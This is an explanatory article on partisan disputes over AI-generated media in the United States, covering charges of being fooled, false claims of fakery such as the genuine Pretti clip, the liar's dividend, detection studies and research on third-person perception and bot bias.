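# Accusations of being fooled by AI-generated media in partisan conflict

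## The two accusations and where they come from

People discussing politics online now often argue about whether a picture or video is real. Two accusations recur. The first, the charge of being fooled, is that a person or group took AI-generated media for real, whether or not they did. The second, the false claim of fakery, is that genuine footage or audio, or a true report, is AI-generated or otherwise fabricated. Most of the research on both accusations and most of the well-documented disputes come from the United States.

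One of those disputes began in Minneapolis, where federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on 24 January 2026. Four days later, an outlet called The News Movement published footage of Pretti that its crew had filmed on 13 January. Biesecker and Bedayn (2026) reported in *Unearthed videos show Alex Pretti scuffling with federal officers in Minneapolis* that agents had forced him to the ground that day after he kicked out the tail light of their vehicle. President Trump shared the clip, and conservative commentators cited it as proof that Pretti had been the aggressor. Many people on the other side replied that it was AI. Molloy (2026) collected their comments in *“That's AI” (It Isn't)*, including "This is AI. JFC people are stupid" and an obscene message to somebody who had shared the clip. But the clip was genuine, as the BBC's verification unit got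 a 97% facial recognition match, a local lawyer had filmed the same scuffle, and a spokesperson for Pretti's family confirmed that the man was Pretti.

That same week Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, made the opposite mistake. He displayed a picture on the Senate floor in which agents surround Pretti and one points a gun at his head. Somebody had made it by running a blurry frame of bystander video through an AI enhancement tool, which left one agent without a head. X users demanded an apology. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), Durbin's office admitted that staff had not noticed the alteration until afterwards.

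Molloy's comments are a selection, so they don't show how many people dismissed the clip. Thompson, Hsu and Myers write in *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America's political crisis* that people "widely" dismissed some real material from Minneapolis as AI, but they give no count either.

### Terms, and four possible results

Synthetic media are pictures, audio or video wholly or partly generated by AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word first referred to pornography with celebrities' faces swapped in.

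A cheapfake is a crude edit or a real clip with a false caption, and making one requires no AI. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), a law review article, opens with a crude edit from 2018. Someone took a photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up a paper target, and replaced the target with the US Constitution. The fakes were poor, but they went viral and many people believed them. In Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?*, Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda at Georgetown University, offered the example of a genuine photograph of a fire in the Amazon with a caption placing it in Los Angeles.

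If an item is either genuine or synthetic, and a speaker calls it either genuine or fake, there are four possible results.

| | The speaker calls it fake | The speaker calls it genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The item is synthetic | Correct charge of being fooled | Mistaken defence of a fake |
| The item is genuine | False claim of fakery | Correct defence of real footage |

Durbin's critics correctly accused him of being fooled. Those who dismissed the 13 January clip as fake were wrong. Snopes' *Real videos show confrontation between Alex Pretti and federal officers* correctly defended real footage.

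Some people mistakenly defended fake pictures of Ilhan Omar, a Democratic representative from Minnesota. A man sprayed her with cider vinegar at a town hall meeting, and within a day AI-made photographs were circulating that showed her smiling beside him, in some of them with a wad of cash. Ted Howze, a former Republican candidate for Congress, posted one on Facebook as evidence that she had staged the attack. According to Mother Jones, a few commenters objected that the picture looked AI-generated, a majority thought it was real, and others were unsure and asked where it had come from. The table has no column for people who were unsure, although that was a sensible response.

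The table also leaves out what the accused person believed, and a charge of being fooled depends on that. During the same winter, the White House posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist, altered to add tears to her face. When journalists asked about it, a White House spokesman answered that the memes would continue. White House staff seem to have known the picture was altered, so an opponent who accused them of falling for it would be wrong, even though the picture was fake. The accusation would be correct about followers who believed the tears were real.

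Images that mix real events with AI-generated detail cause more trouble. The picture that Durbin displayed counts as synthetic because AI generated part of it, but agents did surround Pretti and shoot him. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) describes how a friend who is told "This is fake" may hear a defence of the agents, when the speaker meant only that software had altered the image. A correct accusation can therefore start a second quarrel about whose side the speaker is on. The picture also led some users to think Pretti had a weapon in his right hand, where verified footage showed a phone.

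Someone who calls a cheapfake such as the Amazon photograph "AI" is right that the post is misleading but wrong about the reason, because the photograph is real. DiResta calls a picture "real" if it is a genuine photograph, and "true" only if its context is also accurate. The table sorts items by whether they are real, but many of the arguments are about whether they are true.

### "You fell for AI", said of a genuine clip

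Someone who accuses another person of being fooled by AI-generated media claims both that the item is synthetic and that the other person believed it was real. If the item is genuine, the second claim may well be true, since the target correctly believed it was real. "You fell for AI" is then both an accusation of being fooled and a false claim of fakery, and only the accuser is mistaken about the footage.

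Saying "That's AI" can imply an insult. In Webworm's *Not AI. Very Real*, David Farrier recalls that the phrase became a common refrain when obvious fakes were fooling everyone's parents, and he gives its subtext as "That's AI, you absolute idiot." He admits he had the same knee-jerk reaction to the genuine Pretti clip. In his account, a phrase people had learned as a correct charge against gullible relatives carried over to a real video.

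### From "fake news" to the liar's dividend

People denied true evidence long before they could blame AI for it. Thompson and colleagues recall that after police killed George Floyd in 2020, one video claimed his death was faked, though Facebook users shared it only about 100 times. The usual phrase for such denials in those years was "fake news". Chesney and Citron sometimes use it to mean a fabricated story. They also describe the use that President Trump and like-minded broadcasters had by then made familiar, as a label for hostile reporting, shorthand for the view that journalists are corrupt and biased, and "a useful substitute for argument" against damaging factual claims.

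The label "fake news" discredits a source. Once a politician's supporters accept that a newspaper is fake news, he doesn't have to answer any particular story in it. A recording is harder to dismiss this way, because the audience can watch the politician say the words, whoever broadcasts them. Chesney and Citron expected deepfakes to remove that difficulty, so that "fake news" would grow into "deep-fake news". They posted a draft of their article in July 2018, when the fakes in circulation were still fairly crude, and the *California Law Review* published it in 2019.

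1. Some of the most dangerous lies are denials. The liar invents nothing and merely says that a real event never happened.
2. Machine learning lets people fabricate convincing audio and video, and the public gradually learns this, in part because others take care to warn it.
3. Somebody faces an accusation that rests on a genuine recording, and denounces the recording as a deepfake.
4. The audience has learned to doubt recordings, and can turn that doubt on an authentic one as easily as on a doctored one.
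5. The liar therefore becomes more credible, and may escape accountability for something he really did.

Chesney and Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit someone gets from falsely calling true, damaging evidence fake. The liar doesn't have to make a deepfake or even know how. Chesney and Citron also considered liars who would fabricate a video to contradict an accusation, but they thought this was high-risk because someone might expose the fraud. A denial alone leaves no forged file to examine. They found it perverse that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, which means that warning people about deepfakes also helps liars.

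The weak point is step 4. The argument works only if warnings mostly make people more suspicious of everything. If warnings instead taught people to tell genuine recordings from fabricated ones, false denials would fail more often as the public learned more. In 2019 Chesney and Citron had no measurements to show that warnings mostly raise suspicion, but they did argue that people readily accept what suits them, so the existence of deepfakes gives people an excuse to reject evidence they dislike. Researchers have since tested the dividend itself in survey experiments. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that it appeared when people read about a scandal but mostly not when they watched it on video.

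The Minneapolis dispute also differs from the case that Chesney and Citron imagined, in which a liar knows that the recording is authentic and has something to hide. As Molloy points out, the people who called the 13 January clip AI were ordinary users with nothing to hide, upset by footage that complicated a story they cared about. Most of them probably meant what they wrote. A person can therefore make a false claim of fakery without lying or gaining anything from it.

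### How good and how common the fakes were in 2026

The argument has more force now than when Chesney and Citron made it, because the fakes are much better. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a video model with synchronised dialogue and sound effects in September 2025. OpenAI had closed the product by the end of April 2026, but other companies kept developing video models. The Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2 on 24 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*, reports that it generates up to 30 seconds of high-definition video in a single pass, with speech, sound effects and music, which is long enough for a standard American campaign ad. DiResta told Mother Jones that it had become "virtually impossible" for people to tell real still pictures and audio from fakes unaided.

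Viewers still do somewhat better than that with video. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on clips of a single person speaking in public, some real and some from seven recent video models. Viewers identified 52.6% of the generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones correctly. The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is a little strong, because viewers called generated clips fake about twice as often as real ones, while random guessing would produce equal rates.

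In other studies, people came closer to guessing. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 36 clips. Participants called 43% of the clips made from a text prompt AI-generated, but also 36% of the real footage. They did much better on clips that a model had animated from a still image, recognising 79% of them. With only six clips for each method, the exact figures deserve little weight. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used videos closer to the Minneapolis material. Its twenty reviewers recognised 60.3% of the generated crisis videos but called 22.8% of the real ones generated. At that rate, a fair number of viewers will mistake a genuine clip of a shooting for AI, whatever their politics.

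American voters saw a lot of AI-generated media before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads generated or enhanced with AI by 4 September, with just under $80 million in spending, up from 33 ads and about $20 million in May. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the 164 ads, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. The count had passed 220 by mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report on the spending.

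The Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put all political ad spending at almost $3 billion by 9 August. The AI ads on the September list made up less than 3% of that, if the two tallies cover the same kinds of advertising. The true share is higher, because the project finds AI ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own coders, and expects to miss some. Automated detection also misses AI content. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tested its image classifier on 340 pictures, half of them AI-made, and the reported error rates imply that the classifier missed about a third of the AI-made ones.

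Some ads on such a list are plainly cartoons that could not fool anybody. Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas, released a realistic one against the Democrat James Talarico. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) explains that a synthetic Talarico delivers remarks the real one had made, with some of the wording changed and some of the context removed. The ad is therefore a deepfake, though a viewer who concluded that Talarico had said roughly those things would not be entirely wrong. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about fakes duping voters, which he does not consider the main harm. Chesney and Citron had raised the danger of such dismissals only at the end of their survey of harms, after many pages on fakes that deceive.

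No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI in their ads, though many states require disclosure in potentially deceptive ones. On the September list, 69% of the ads carried no AI disclaimer. A disclaimer is one kind of provenance label, a notice or attached record of how a piece of media was made or where it came from. Some labels are visible, like the words "Imagined with AI" on pictures from Meta's generator, and others are in a file's metadata, where software can read them.

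## How the charge of having been fooled is used

Most uses of the charge follow the same sequence. Someone shares a fake that suits their side, and someone else exposes it. Opponents spread the exposure to ridicule the person who was fooled, and some treat that person's mistake as a trait of the whole party. The accused then responds or stays silent. Nearly all of these steps took place over one weekend in the autumn of 2025 with a story on the Fox News website.

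### The Fox News story about food stamps

That October, a government shutdown was about to interrupt payments from SNAP, the federal food-aid programme also known as food stamps. AI-generated videos were circulating in which fictitious women, presented as SNAP recipients, complained about the cut. On Friday 31 October Fox published an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, the article quoted a mother who said that feeding her children was the taxpayer's job, and mentioned that Brett Cooper, a Fox contributor, had called the video "insane" on her YouTube channel.

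Other journalists noticed quickly, and DePaolo collected their reactions in *‘Gobsmacking’: Media Industry Observers Call Out Fox News’s Website for Getting Duped*. Tim Miller of The Bulwark, a site critical of Trump, made a seven-minute video titled "Fox News Got Duped by AI—and Lied About It". Andrew Kaczynski of CNN posted the old and new headlines side by side, and his colleague Brian Stelter called the episode "gobsmacking". Wilkins covered it for the technology site Futurism in *Fox News Falls for AI-Generated Footage of Poor People*, under the label "Fell For It Award".

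The new headline in Kaczynski's screenshots was "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral". Fox had kept some of the quotations, added that the video appeared to be AI-generated, and dropped the passage about its contributor. Techdirt's *Fox News Fell For AI-Generated Rage Bait* points out that the rewritten article kept the old web address and time stamp, so readers following an old link would not know it had changed. Fox eventually added an editor's note at the bottom, admitting that it had reported on apparently AI-generated videos "without noting that". Techdirt objected that this misdescribes the error. The objection is fair, because Fox did more than omit a label. Its original story was about threats, and there were no threats to report if the women weren't real.

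The critics also used the mistake to characterize Fox and its audience. Techdirt argued that the network's "entire editorial model is designed to be fooled" by such material, because it looks for stories that confirm what its audience already believes. Miller said that Fox had picked people who would "play into the racial prejudice of your audience" (the women in the videos were Black). The episode is weak evidence for either claim. It shows that Fox published without adequate checks and then corrected the story in a way that was easy to miss. But the writer was a freelance production assistant, and showing that the whole network works like this would require counting how often its stories relied on fakes and comparing that with other outlets. The critics offered no measure of how many readers believed the videos.

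A stronger criticism, made by both Miller and Molloy, is that the story would have been bad journalism even if the videos had been real, because a few angry people on TikTok can't represent the roughly 41 million who rely on SNAP. Techdirt calls this "nut picking", which means finding one person who says something outrageous and presenting them as typical.

One reader who commented on the Techdirt article doubted that "fooled" was the right word, saying that Fox never asks whether such material is true. If the reader is right, Fox never believed the videos and so was not fooled by them. Accusing Fox of indifference to the truth would be more serious, but harder to prove.

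### Cases from both parties

On 11 December 2025 Keith Edwards, a Democratic strategist, posted a picture of President Trump leaning on a walker. His caption began with "BREAKING" and said the image had leaked moments after Trump signed an order banning states from regulating AI. Duke (2025), in *Image Showing President Trump Using Walker Is NOT Real*, reported that Google's Gemini chatbot found in the image SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI tools. The picture spread to Facebook, Threads and Bluesky, and Atlanta Black Star (2025) described users debating how realistic it looked before asking where it came from. Many readers asked Snopes whether it was genuine.

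Edwards probably wasn't fooled. Snopes' *Don't fall for photo showing Trump using walker* (2025) found that he appeared to be the first to share the picture, and using a fake photograph to announce that states may no longer regulate AI looks like a joke about the order. MEAWW's *Is image showing Donald Trump falling on a grassy surface real?* traced many copies of another fake picture of Trump to Edwards's accounts. The charge of being fooled therefore fits the followers who believed him, while Edwards could be accused of deceiving them, unless he was joking.

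The Republican case from Easter 2026 is simpler. Iranian forces shot down an American F-15E on Good Friday, 3 April. US forces rescued the pilot that day and the second crew member, a colonel, on Easter Sunday. The government released no photographs, but a pro-Trump account on X posted a supposed rescue photo of a smiling airman with an American flag across his lap. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas shared it with the words "This is so awesome". Representative Mike Lawler of New York added "God Bless America!", and Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, wrote that God was sending a message to America's enemies. Briceño (2026), in *These photos of F-15 airmen being rescued from Iran aren't real*, noted that the colonel's hand seemed to have an extra finger and that the flag didn't fold as cloth does. She also found a "Made with AI" label on one post.

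The Daily Beast then compiled the mocking responses. Ron Filipkowski, editor-in-chief of the anti-Trump outlet MeidasTouch, told Lawler to make sure he wasn't posting "AI slop from a BS right-wing influencer". Billy Binion of the libertarian magazine *Reason* wrote that the governor of Texas should not be sharing an obviously fake photo. Binion's complaint is about a governor's duties and would apply whatever Abbott's party. The picture was less misleading than most fakes because the rescue it claimed to show had happened.

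The exposure can also come long after the mistake. On 17 March 2026 Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan and a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, joked to a student group about AI "fearmongering". Seconds later he described a video of "completely autonomous" Chinese robot soldiers on a training course and told the students how much it had scared him. The website Heartland Signal obtained the audio and published it in June, about seven weeks before the Democratic primary that would choose his opponent. Its article, *Mike Rogers falls for AI hoax seconds after dismissing tech fears* (2026), cites a fact-check by the German broadcaster DW, in which a ballistics expert noted that the robots' rifles sometimes ejected no shells. Rogers had posted the video on LinkedIn a month after that fact-check came out.

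The recording is unusually good evidence that Rogers was fooled, because he described his belief aloud. Critics of Abbott and Lawler had to infer from a repost that the two men believed the picture. A spokesman for the Michigan Democratic Party used the story to make a largely unrelated criticism, that Rogers was dismissing people's worries about costs while getting rich from industries he used to regulate. Raw Story's *'Scared me': Uncovered audio catches GOP candidate falling for fake AI video* (2026) brought the story to a wider audience within a day.

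### From one person to a party

The targets so far have mostly been individuals, but the charge can also be extended to everyone who votes the same way. When Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, posted a fake letter announcing the resignation of the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Gizmodo's headline, *MAGA Senator Mike Lee Falls for Fake Letter*, named only Lee, but the subheading was "Why are President Trump's supporters so easy to fool on social media?" Futurism, which had mocked Fox, also ran an article titled "Liberals Are Falling for Extremely Obvious AI Fakes", so one outlet can make the same generalisation about either side.

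Sometimes the charge is aimed at an audience or a generation rather than a party. In September 2025 the podcast host Joe Rogan told a guest about a video of Tim Walz, the Democratic governor of Minnesota, dancing in an anti-Trump T-shirt, and then learned that it was AI-generated. AlterNet's *'Total moron': Joe Rogan ripped over bizarre explanation* quotes an influencer who placed Rogan, "like much of his audience", among the Generation X and baby boomers who fall for AI slop, though the incident gave no evidence about his audience.

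Cases like these reach the news because someone prominent did something embarrassing. Politicians who saw the airman picture and ignored it don't get reported. To learn whether one party falls for fakes more often, researchers would need to know how many fakes each side saw and how many people on each side believed them, and embarrassing posts don't provide either figure. People may still find it natural to generalise from these cases to a whole party, because they tend to think media influence others more than themselves, which researchers call third-person perception.

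Partisans can also accuse the other party of dishonesty. In September 2026, a fake picture of Trump kissing an aide, Natalie Harp, drew millions of views. A headline in The Western Journal, a conservative site, blamed Democrats: *Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax of Trump Kissing Young Woman Goes Viral* (Austin, 2026). This headline portrays Democrats as liars, whereas Gizmodo's subheading portrays Republicans as gullible. Two headlines can't show that left and right generally differ in this way, but the accusations require different evidence. Calling a group gullible requires evidence that its members believed the fake, while calling them liars requires evidence that they made it or knew it was fake.

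### How the accused respond

The usual replies differ in whether they concede that the item is synthetic and that the accused believed it.

Deleting a post doesn't explicitly admit a mistake. According to *Fake AI Photo of F-15 Crew Rescue in Iran Spreads* (2026), Abbott and Paxton deleted the airman picture after X attached a community note, a correction that users write and that appears once contributors with differing views rate it helpful. Lawler removed his post too. Deletion stops that copy from spreading, but people who have already seen the picture don't learn from the deletion that it was fake, and critics keep screenshots. The news that the picture was fake also didn't reach everyone. Three days after Abbott was mocked, Representative John McGuire of Virginia, a former Navy SEAL, put the same picture in a campaign newsletter. His spokesperson admitted to Cville Right Now that it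 was "not real" and would not comment further.

In silent editing, a publisher leaves a page up but changes its claims without telling readers. Fox did this and added a note only afterwards. Fox conceded in the new text that the videos were synthetic, but it did not admit there or in the note that anyone at Fox had believed them.

A person who replies "It was a joke" concedes that the item is fake but denies having believed it. Some users took Edwards's post as a joke, though he had not answered Snopes's question about whether it was satire. The reply is hard to test, because a satirist and an embarrassed partisan would both give it. The person's behavior before anyone objected is better evidence. Someone who was joking might have told a worried follower so, or posted from an account where people expect jokes.

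Even an obvious joke can mislead people once it spreads beyond such an account. In August 2025 the television anchor Chris Cuomo raged about a clip of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman, giving a speech about a jeans advertisement starring the actress Sydney Sweeney. The clip was a deepfake, which Salon's *NewsNation’s Cuomo falls for AOC Sydney Sweeney deepfake* (2025) traces to an Instagram account called MemeRunnerGPT.

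Others reply that the fake still shows something true. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, a picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat drew millions of views, and many Republicans shared it while criticising the Biden administration's response to the disaster. *AI-generated images have become a new form of propaganda this election season* (Huo, 2024) reports that Senator Lee deleted his post after a community note appeared. Amy Kremer, who represented Georgia on the Republican National Committee, kept hers up. She wrote that she didn't know where the photo came from and that "honestly, it doesn't matter", because it was "emblematic of the trauma and pain people are living through".

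Kremer had a point about the trauma, since the hurricane had devastated whole communities. A painting of a flood victim can express that without misleading anybody. But the picture's origin matters because people who took it for a photograph thought they were looking at a particular child whom nobody had yet helped, and some of them drew conclusions about the government from it.

Rogan's version was weaker. He admitted that he had fallen for the Walz video, and said he believed it because he knew Walz was "capable of doing something that's dumb". That gives nobody else a reason to think worse of Walz. If a real video would have counted against the governor, learning that it was fake should have weakened the case against him. Rogan's admission didn't end the ridicule. NDTV's *Joe Rogan Falls For Fake AI Video Of Governor Tim Walz* (2025) describes the mockery of his mistake, and the clip of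 his explanation then went viral too.

Somebody who has shared a fake could change the subject by blaming the other side for it. The White House gave this kind of reply, though it was not accused of being fooled, when Nover and Waldvogel asked about the Harp picture for *REVEALED* (2026). It correctly called the picture clearly fake, but added that it was coming from Democrats with "nothing of substance". The reporters had found no clear origin for the picture. A fake that embarrasses Trump needn't come from a Democrat, because people also make fakes for money. The content creator Jeremy Carrasco told Fortune (2026) that most AI videos of immigration agents confronting people probably came from accounts looking for clicks.

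In 2024 Trump gave a milder answer after sharing AI-generated pictures suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Asked whether he feared a lawsuit from her, he replied that somebody else had generated them, Michigan Public (2024) reported. His reply may address who made the pictures, but not whether he believed them or checked before posting.

### When officials post fakes openly

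All these replies assume that sharing a fake normally means believing it. Trump's online habits have weakened that assumption. PolitiFact counted 36 posts using AI on his Truth Social account after the start of his second term. In 21 of them the AI content promoted his image or his administration's, and in 12 it degraded his opponents. The White House account on X posted at least 14 more. One obviously fake picture, a reply to criticism of his accepting a jet from Qatar, showed the Statue of Liberty with a sign round its neck reading "gift from a foreign nation".

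Alex Mahadevan, a media-literacy specialist, told DW that such content is "not designed to deceive the viewer". He called it "rage bait" that carries a political message and is meant to enrage opponents. DiResta, speaking to Huo, compared making and sharing such images to fandom, a way for supporters to show which side they are on. If an opponent replies "you fell for AI", supporters can laugh at them for missing the joke.

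The charge is harder to judge when the fake is realistic. In November 2026 Trump reposted a video in which an imitation of the voice of Rachel Maddow, a liberal television host, praised him. Comic Sands' *Rachel Maddow Has Blunt Response After Trump Shares 'AI Slop' Video* (2026) relays her complaint. Either Trump was fooled into thinking the voice was hers, or he knew it was not and passed a deepfake to followers who might not know. The repost alone doesn't show which, and his long record of knowingly posting AI images makes either possible.

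Trump's opponents can be wrong about who posted an AI-generated image, a mistake that the usual accusations of being fooled don't cover. Novak (2026), in *People Are Generating a Flood of Fake News About Trump*, describes users who take one of Trump's own strange AI images, make it slightly stranger, and post the result as though Trump had published it. Many people who see the altered version know it is AI-generated but believe that he posted it. Telling them that they fell for AI would miss their mistake, and a detection tool that confirmed the picture was synthetic would not correct it.

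### What the ridicule does

Nobody seems to have measured how this kind of ridicule affects its targets, onlookers, or what either group later shares. Several studies of public correction have examined fairly similar questions.

The least encouraging evidence comes from an experiment on Twitter (now X). In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) identified 2,000 users who had shared false political news and studied what they did after another user corrected them. MIT News reported that the corrected users then retweeted news that was lower in quality and more partisan, with more toxic language. Being corrected in public by a stranger is somewhat like being ridiculed, though a factual correction is presumably gentler than an insult.

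A much larger study found less harm and no improvement. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a community note appeared on one of their posts. They compared these posts with others on which a note was proposed but never went public. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by about −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material posted 10.2% more afterwards. They may also have produced about 8% more misleading posts, but that result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

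These findings are compatible with the Twitter experiment, because Mosleh and colleagues found an effect in retweets but none in original posts, and the later study excluded retweets. Chuai and colleagues' closest comparison to ridicule was between corrections after which moral outrage rose in the fact-checking replies and corrections after which it didn't. They found no detectable difference in how much the corrected users went on to post. However, angry replies are not necessarily mocking, and the researchers couldn't observe whether the users read them. The data end in June 2024 and cover misleading posts of every kind, so the results may not apply to a person being laughed at by thousands for sharing an AI picture.

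Embarrassment doesn't seem to have taught Lee or Abbott much. Lee posted the fake resignation letter after deleting the hurricane picture. A month before the airman picture, Abbott had shared a clip from the video game *War Thunder* as footage of an American warship shooting down an Iranian plane. These two cases are weak evidence, though, because a politician who learned from one mistake would not be in the news for a second.

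Onlookers get angrier after a fact-checking note appears on a misleading post. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) collected 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts and compared those written just before a note appeared with those written just after. A language model scored the emotion in each reply from 0 to 1. Anger rose by 13.2%, and moral outrage, calculated by multiplying the anger and disgust scores, rose by 16.0%. The absolute changes were small, with the average anger score rising from 0.154 to 0.174. Disgust increased only in replies to political posts.

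The anger doesn't show whether onlookers changed their minds. Some people may have been angry with the post's author for misleading them, and others with the people who wrote the note, although the researchers' checks suggested that most replies were aimed at the post or its author. On average, 82% of the replies to a post came before its note appeared, so many of the people who wrote them may never have seen the correction.

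Studies of ordinary fact-checks have found different results in different countries on whether exposing a politician's mistake reduces the politician's support. Huo describes one in which fact-checks changed how Australians felt about their politicians. In another, fact-checks of Trump changed what Americans believed about the particular facts but not their opinion of him.

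## Why each side thinks the other is easier to fool

People who conclude from one politician's embarrassing post that a whole party is gullible probably already had a low opinion of that party's judgement. Survey researchers were measuring such opinions before AI-generated pictures became common, mostly by asking about fake news.

Researchers measure third-person perception by subtraction. A survey asks people to rate, on the same scale, how much fake news influences them, voters of their own party and voters of the other party. Suppose a Democrat answers 2 for herself, 3 for Democrats and 4 for Republicans. Subtracting her own rating from the Republicans' rating gives a gap of two points, and subtracting the Democrats' rating from it gives a gap of one point. A positive gap means that she thinks Republicans are more influenced.

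Jang and Kim (2018) surveyed 1,299 Americans for *Third person effects of fake news*. Republican and Democratic voters each thought that fake news influenced the other party's voters more than it influenced themselves or others in their own party. *People view their political opponents as being more influenced by fake news* (Dolan, 2018) adds that the difference was larger among people who identified strongly with a party. Jang's explanation was that voters like to think they are smarter than others and hard to sway with falsehoods.

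The two parties can't both be right about which of them fake news influences more. The survey can't show which one is wrong, or whether both are, because it recorded opinions about influence and didn't measure it. Jang told Dolan that much of the debate about fake news has the same weakness. "Influence" is also a looser word than "fooled", since a false story can deepen someone's dislike of a candidate even if they doubt it, and someone can believe the story without changing their vote.

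Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University, ran three studies in the United States and Singapore. Participants thought they were less influenced by deepfakes than other people and better at spotting them. The third study included a detection test, and the gap people saw between themselves and others did not predict how well they could tell fake from real. The gaps were larger among people with high cognitive ability, so intelligence doesn't seem to protect against this confidence. However, Ahmed asked about other people in general, not about the other party.

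### Why the other party is an easy target

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, asked roughly 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States to rate how well they, their friends and family, and people in general can identify false or misleading news. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave themselves an average of 5.13, their friends and family 4.17, and people in general 3.27. The British averages were nearly the same. In these surveys, 77% of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable to such news than they were, while 18% thought the reverse.

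Altay and Acerbi warn against treating all of the 77% as overconfident, since some of them really are less vulnerable than most people. The participants came from an online panel and typically had a bachelor's degree, so they may have been better than the public at judging news. Still, no more than half of any population can be better than its median member, and 77% is well above half.

The ratings fell with social distance, from oneself to friends to strangers. Altay and Acerbi didn't ask about parties, but they cite earlier work that found a wider gap for members of an opposing group, and for many partisans the other party's voters are also strangers. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why so many Democrats liked the theory that fake news won Trump the 2016 election. The theory is comfortable for the losing side, which can explain its defeat without conceding that the winner's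 voters had reasons for their choice.

These opinions may also help accusations spread. In two further surveys, Altay and Acerbi showed people alarming headlines about misinformation, and those who considered misinformation more dangerous were more willing to like and share them. The belief that distant others can't spot falsehoods was one of the better predictors of that worry, though the correlation was modest (0.30 in the United States and 0.26 in Britain). A headline about the other side falling for an AI picture would presumably appeal to the same readers, although the surveys didn't include one.

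### Calling opponents bots

The closest parallel to accusations about AI comes from research on social bots, accounts that pose as people but are run at least partly by software. Calling an account a bot is like calling a picture AI-generated, because both are claims about where something came from, and both let the speaker avoid addressing its content.

In *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023) showed 491 Americans short political tweets and asked whether a human or a bot had written each one, from 1 (definitely a human) to 7 (definitely a bot). Republicans rated liberal tweets 3.69 on average, while Democrats rated them 3.17. Democrats rated conservative tweets 4.39 on average, while Republicans rated them 3.82. Each party was therefore more suspicious of the other side's tweets than the other side was.

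The researchers compared the two parties' ratings of the same tweets because a comparison within one party can mislead. Democrats were far more suspicious of conservative tweets than of liberal ones, but most political bots in the 2016 campaign supported Trump, so some of that extra suspicion was reasonable rather than biased. Republicans rated liberal and conservative tweets about equally.

A second experiment used eight tweets from ordinary users and eight from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian operation that interfered in American political debate in 2016. Participants did notice a difference, giving the Russian tweets 4.26 on average and the ordinary ones 3.29. The partisan bias was just as large for the genuine tweets as for the Russian ones, so it led people to dismiss real opponents as machines. (The paper calls the Russian accounts bots, but it also calls the agency a troll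 factory, and trolls are usually people. That makes "fake accounts" a safer description.)

In their last experiment, Schweitzer and colleagues showed 500 people a tweet praising a politician of the other party, telling some that a human had posted it and others that a bot had. Those told it came from a bot trusted its message less, with an average rating of 1.72 out of 7 compared with 3.02 for those told it came from a human, and they also took it less seriously.

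Falsely accusing something of being AI-generated probably does more damage when it is a picture than when it is an argument. An argument for lower taxes is equally sound whether a bot or a person posts it. But a picture of a shooting is useful as evidence only if a camera took it, so a person who wrongly decides that it's AI-generated discards all the evidence it provides.

People also overestimate how many bots there are. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), participants estimated on average that 31.9% of social media accounts were bots, while an academic estimate for Twitter in 2017 was 9% to 15%. They rated the influence of bots on others at 3.1 out of 5 and on themselves at 2.0. After they tried to tell bots from people in a set of profiles, without learning whether they were right, their average estimate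 rose to 37.8%, and the gap between perceived influence on others and on themselves grew slightly. The study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may have caused some of the change.

How good people thought they were at recognising bots explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they did. This agrees with Ahmed's result for deepfakes, so a confident claim that an account is a bot deserves little more weight than a hesitant one.

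Partisans may also disagree about whom bots are meant to influence. *Not Our Kind of Crowd!*, a study of Twitter users, reports in its online appendix the extent to which participants thought people create bots to influence Democrats. Republicans gave an average rating of 3.88 and Democrats 3.19.

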